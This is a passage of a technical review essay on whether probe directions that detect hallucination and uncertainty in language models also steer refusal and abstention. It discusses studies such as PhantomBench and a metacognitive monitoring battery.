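The measured value is about six times that, but the two directions are still nearly at right angles. A second detecting direction, computed from the difference in average activations, had a cosine of −0.06 with the refusing direction.

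The first cosine was between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models from three families, and almost identical in Gemma before and after instruction tuning. Galeone and colleagues suggest that pretraining fixes this geometry. Their word lists suggest a duller explanation. Both directions add "I" and subtract "The", while "It" counts positively in one and negatively in the other. If all the rows had the same length and were at right angles, lists of ten and eight words with this overlap would give

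(1 + 1 − 1)/√(10 × 8) ≈ 0.11

The researchers used the same lists for every model, so similar cosines are not surprising.

A large angle also doesn't mean that anything has gone wrong. Suppose that invented names raise two quantities in the activations by the same amount, but the second also varies widely from question to question. A good probe mostly ignores the second quantity, because the variation hides the difference. A steering vector that copies the difference raises both. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied a whole family of directions between these two extremes:

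w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations with and without a concept, Σ describes how much the activations vary within each group, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ takes that variation into account, and a very large λ gives the plain difference between the averages. In three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, the best direction for probing truthfulness or sentiment was never the best for steering it. Steering with the best truthfulness probe had only 21 to 64 percent as much effect on the models' answers as steering with the plain difference.

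### One direction that does both jobs

Galeone and colleagues contrast invented names with a case in which the same direction both detects a behaviour and controls it. When asked for JSON, a data format that begins with a curly bracket, Gemma always wrapped it in a code block, which begins with three backticks. They subtracted the row for the backticks from the row for the bracket. The resulting direction distinguished wrapped answers from unwrapped ones, and adding it in the last few layers removed the wrapping from every answer. None of 100 random directions did this.

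That success was almost guaranteed, because the direction measures the difference in score between the only two tokens the model was likely to produce. There is no such pair of tokens for refusing to answer a question. When the researchers made a format direction from activations instead, it was nearly at right angles to the first direction.

They therefore conclude that a low cosine does not mark a behaviour as hard to steer. The cosine between independently made directions is close to chance for both behaviours. The two directions that detect invented names are nearly at right angles to each other (cosine 0.11), so there is no single detecting direction whose angle could show whether the behaviour is hard to steer. The format case differs because the direction that controls the behaviour also detects it, whereas the refusing direction detects invented names poorly, with an AUROC of about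 0.7.

Llama 3.2 1B refused every question about an invented name, even though its cosine was 0.20, about as low as Gemma's. It answered questions about real things, so it must have used some information about which names were real. The contrast between the two models is therefore not a double dissociation in Teuber's sense, although Galeone and colleagues call it one.

### Pushing Gemma to refuse

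"Failed control" also overstates what happened when the researchers steered Gemma. Adding the detecting direction made from word lists reduced made-up answers from about 70 to 40 percent, and Gemma still answered all 50 real questions. Adding the direction made from activations did increase made-up answers. Boosting an SAE latent for unfamiliar names had no effect, but this may be specific to that latent, since Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found in *Do I Know This Entity?* that SAE directions for recognising names did change how often a chat model refused.

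To improve on the detecting direction, Galeone and colleagues rotated it towards the refusing one:

d(θ) = cos θ · d(detect) + sin θ · d⊥

where d⊥ is the part of the refusing direction at right angles to the detecting one. At 15 degrees, the mixture is 0.97 of the first and 0.26 of the second. On new questions, this raised refusals from 40 to 73 percent for obviously invented names and from 13 to 60 percent for subtler inventions, such as the "Treaty of Valmora". Gemma wrongly refused one of 55 real questions.

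The researchers did not try the unrotated direction on these questions, so it is unclear how much of this repair came from the rotation. In the small test they used to choose the angle, Gemma refused 12 of 20 questions without steering, 17 with the unrotated direction and 18 with the rotated one.

### A right answer or an admission of ignorance

In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) gave 500 trivia questions to seven models of up to 7 billion parameters and trained probes to recognise when an answer would be wrong. They then steered each model along the probe's direction at six strengths, but this did not correct any of the wrong answers.

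The probes were weak, with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.73, and in the five largest models the probabilities of the output words predicted errors better than the probes did. The researchers also added the vector at only one position. But the main problem is that they counted only a right answer as a correction. Someone who realises they don't know the capital of Nauru can't produce it by trying harder, but they can admit they don't know. The researchers would have counted a steered model that admitted this as a failure.

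Sadeghi and Becker counted such admissions. They asked their three models 4,000 questions from PopQA, the dataset that Fonseca Rivera and Africa had used, and sampled five more answers to each question. They then steered the models towards "unknown", using the average difference between the questions where none of the six answers was right and the other questions.

| Increase in "I don't know" answers, in percentage points | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 3 12B |
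|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers the model seldom repeated | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| The same, steered with the probe's direction | 32 | 28 | 18 |
| The same, steered in a random direction | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| Wrong answers the model nearly always repeated | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Right answers | 7 | 3 | 1 |

A probe's direction can control whether a model declines to answer, and in two of the three models it worked about as well as the average difference. It had much less effect on the models' consistent errors. The models had already declined most of the questions with no right answer, so "unknown" may reflect a readiness to decline more than missing knowledge.

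### Whether models use their own uncertainty

In these experiments, the researchers supplied the control. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether models supply it themselves. They asked four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions and measured their confidence, then repeated the questions with an added option to abstain and advice to be careful. Low confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second. Steering Gemma 3 27B towards high confidence made it abstain less, and steering it towards low confidence made it abstain more.

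The researchers made that vector by comparing questions on which an answer was far ahead of abstaining with questions on which it was only slightly ahead, so the vector may partly represent the choice to abstain. The results still suggest that monitoring and control are connected in these models when the prompt allows them to abstain. A fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained only 4 percent of the time even when the prompt allowed it.

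Without such a prompt, the connection may be weaker. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores ten models gave to words that begin an answer with the scores they gave to words that begin an admission of ignorance. The models favoured answering on 27 percent of unanswerable questions. The parts of the network that promote an answer tended to act in earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a failure of control rather than of knowledge.

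But the models also favoured abstaining on about 32 percent of the questions they could have answered. Any imperfect signal produces both kinds of error, whatever threshold a model uses. Strengthening the parts that promote abstaining reduced unsupported answers from 30 to 20 percent and raised needless abstentions from 32 to 42 percent. A small classifier trained on the same parts of the network provides better evidence for the paper's claim. It made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did, so those parts contain information that the models don't fully use in their final scores.

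### Denying that a thing exists, then explaining it

A model's own statements are better evidence of monitoring than a probe's output. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) invented more than 60,000 terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and asked models both whether each one exists and what it means. On average, six widely used models treated an invention as real 16.2 percent of the time when asked whether it existed, and 33.4 percent when asked what it meant. The gap was larger in some other models.

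| Model, on about 1,000 invented terms | Treated the term as real when asked if it exists | Explained what it means |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning effort | 4.1% | 54.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 9.4% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8% | 35.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9% | 9.1% |

If both figures for GPT-OSS cover the same terms, the model explained at least half of them even though it could recognise that they don't exist. That is a much better candidate for monitoring without control than Gemma's answer about Norlandia.

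However, the two questions came in separate conversations. Asking what a term means assumes it has a meaning, and the model may not check this unless someone asks. Failing to check would resemble goal neglect. A stricter test would ask both questions in one conversation. If GPT-OSS denied that a term exists and then defined it, despite an instruction not to describe anything invented, it would be failing to act on its own report. If it declined to define the term, the original fault would be that it hadn't checked.

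### How often models ignore their own judgements

Cacioli's Metacognitive Monitoring Battery comes closest to giving a rate for ordinary use, because each model has to judge the answer it has just given. The battery has 524 questions in six areas, from learning made-up words to comparing numbers. Five of the 20 models tested kept nearly all their answers, a pattern Cacioli classes as consistent with monitoring without control. Eight models withdrew wrong answers at least 15 percentage points more often than right ones.

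The quarter refers to models, not answers, and these five may not have been monitoring at all. In a second paper, *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026), Cacioli checked whether each model's decisions to keep an answer correlated with the answer being right. For two of the five, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 80B Think, the correlation was close to zero (−0.001 and 0.05). The other three passed the screening, so their confidence may reflect a weak signal.

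Cacioli's clearest examples are Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were good at withdrawing wrong answers. On 72 other questions, the models had to choose beforehand whether to answer directly, ask for a hint or decline.

| Model | Extra withdrawals of wrong answers | Chose to answer directly | Credit earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.4 points | 98.6% | 91.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.9 points | 98.6% | 83.7% |
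| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.6 points | 84.7% | 80.3% |

The scoring casts doubt on Cacioli's conclusion that Sonnet and GPT-5.4 monitor their answers but do not regulate what they do. A right answer earned full credit, a right answer with a hint half, and declining a quarter, so answering directly was the best choice whenever a model was more likely than not to be right. Sonnet almost always answered directly and earned more credit than Haiku, which asked for more hints.

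Withdrawing an answer isn't a clean measure of monitoring either. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew more than 90 percent of its answers, though most of them were right, and in 171 cases it also bet that the withdrawn answer was correct.

The battery therefore doesn't show how often models know that an answer is wrong and give it anyway. To measure that, an experimenter would have to let the model revise each answer it withdrew and count how often it submitted the same one again. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* proposes a similar procedure as a practical remedy, in which outside software uses the model's ratings of its own attempts to decide when the model should try again.

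Such software can help only when the ratings contain some information. On six trick questions about made-up words, 17 of the 20 models Cacioli tested got every answer wrong, kept every answer and bet that each was right.
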